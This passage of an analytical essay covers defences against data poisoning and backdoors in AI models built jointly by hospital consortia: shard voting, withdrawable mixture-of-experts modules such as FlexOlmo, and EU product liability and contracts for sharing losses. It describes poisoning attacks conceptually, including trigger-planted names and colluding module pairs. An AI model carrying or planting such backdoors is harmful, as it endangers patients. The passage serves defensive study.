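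With separate models, investigation and repair take much less computation. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) points to SISA, an unlearning framework in which the builder divides the data into shards and trains a model on each. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model for its shard. When each contributor has its own model, the investigator can remove a contributor by ignoring its model's vote, and can find the result for any set of contributors by recounting the votes.

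Suppose the attacker's answer wins by 26 votes to 24 on a scan with the trigger. Removing any two of the 26 votes only ties the result, but removing any three reverses it. There are therefore 2,600 minimal repair sets, and no single contributor is a but-for cause. The investigator can still see all 26 votes and check which ones change when the trigger is removed from the scan. The contributors whose votes change are suspects, but this test can't distinguish those who planted the poison from those who copied it.

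Voting is harder for language models because they write one word piece at a time and can answer in a huge number of ways. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had the models vote on each piece. In one test, they divided 50,000 examples of assistants choosing software tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a small model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to change the tool chosen. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, but running them in parallel would remove the delay.

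They also attacked a vote of 20 models by poisoning a tenth of the data to get names such as "Tesla" into the answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. If the poison was spread evenly, it reached every shard, so the guarantee can't explain this improvement. Each model may have seen too little poison to learn from. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open challenge, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

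### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Models that only vote never learn from each other's data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise for language models using a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel modules, the experts, and a router that decides which of them process each word piece. Each data owner copies a public module and trains the copy on private data alongside the frozen original. The owner then gives the builder only the trained copy and a row of numbers for the router. The builder can combine the modules without training them together.

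The builder can remove all influence of an owner's data by deleting that owner's module and row, unless someone else has copies of the data. When Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but performed about as well on unrelated tasks.

The table shows average scores on 24 tasks for a version with four modules.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
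| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier merging method | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same compute on half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training with twice the compute on all the data | 51.5 |

The model with separately trained modules scored 3.7 points lower than one trained jointly on the same data, though joint training also used twice the compute. The combined model is also larger than the public model. Its full version has eight modules and 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at a time, while the public model has 7 billion.

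Privacy is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues extracted 0.7% of sampled mathematics documents from a model that included the mathematics module, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the router row exposes an average of the owner's private data, as a list of numbers summarising its content.

Modules trained separately still interact once they are combined. A's module can change the numbers that B's module receives, as in the matched adapters. The router also makes the modules compete, so adding one can reduce the influence of another. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that FlexOlmo's training does not produce the best routers for using all the modules together. Each router row learns only to choose between its own module and the public one.

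Shi and colleagues see useful interactions between modules in their results. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and none of the seven models trained on a single private dataset scored above 64.7, but the combined model scored 70.8. The single-dataset models had no public module to fall back on, which weakens this evidence. Still, the design does not guarantee that modules harmless alone will be harmless together. An attacker who controlled two of them could try to train them as a pair.

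The consortium could at least test all 128 selections of its seven private modules, since no selection requires training. A leave-one-source-out test would require only seven of them.

### Making the group pay

These measures don't help a patient whom the model has already harmed. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Courts apply it to harm they can't divide, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house. The group then bears the risk that nobody can prove who did what or that one member can't pay.

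This rule can be hard on a member that did nothing wrong, since a careful hospital with good insurance might have to pay for an attack by a member that has since disappeared. The best defence of the rule is that hospitals in a consortium benefit from the model, choose who else may join and can insist on checks, while the patient can do none of these things. That argument is strong for members who help run the consortium but weaker for a supplier who sent one batch of data and had no say in the training. It hardly applies to a developer whose published model someone else merged with a malicious one.

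Joint and several liability applies only to parties who are already liable on some other ground. If that ground is fault, an innocent hospital owes nothing. Product liability usually doesn't require fault, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an attacker planted.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which revises the EU's product liability rules, counts software as a product. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show which contributor introduced the defect. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's role in causing the damage, such as an attacker's, does not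 reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a model with a backdoor. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives 9 December as the deadline for national laws and notes that the directive covers harm to people but not financial loss alone. The directive also covers damage to private property and data. A patient injured by a wrong diagnosis could therefore claim compensation, but the hospitals couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of retraining.

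It is much less clear whether a hospital that only supplied data is liable. The directive covers makers of defective components, and it defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product or connected with it. Training data arguably fits this definition, but the directive's list of products includes software and not data, and its preamble states that information is not a product. A supplier of data alone therefore seems likely to fall outside the directive, though courts may disagree. A hospital that helps develop the model, or puts its name on it, could be liable as a manufacturer.

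The directive applies more clearly to suppliers of adapters and modules, because they supply software. But it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which would cover many hobbyists' uploads. A component's maker is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. That could protect the developer of a harmless model that became harmful only when merged. Any manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A consortium might try this defence if the backdoor in its model evaded every known detector, but it would have to show that testing the combined model could not have revealed it.

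Claims against parties outside the directive depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the EU's AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss the liability gap, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

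### Shares agreed in advance

Members can also agree by contract how to divide any loss. Suppose hospitals A, B and C agree to bear 50%, 30% and 20%, and all three are liable to a patient for €300,000. The patient collects everything from A, which then recovers €90,000 from B and €60,000 from C. The contract can govern only what the members owe each other, because the directive forbids contractual limits on what the patient may claim.

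The contract should also say what happens if a member can't pay. If C is bankrupt, A and B could divide its €60,000 in the ratio of their own shares. A would then pay €187,500 in total and B would pay €112,500. Without such a clause, A might have to pay C's whole share.

Unlike Shapley shares, fixed shares require no retraining and no agreement on how to measure the backdoor. If the contract ties them to legal entities, a member can't lower its share by opening more accounts. But fixed shares give members little reason to be careful. A hospital with a 2% share bears only 2% of the loss its carelessness causes, and a member that poisons its data on purpose pays no more than its victims do.

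A contract can partly correct this by requiring a member to pay the full loss if the others prove that it supplied poisoned data deliberately or carelessly. This does little against an attacker who joined under a false name and has no assets. The consortium would do better to verify each member's identity and require insurance or a deposit before accepting any data.
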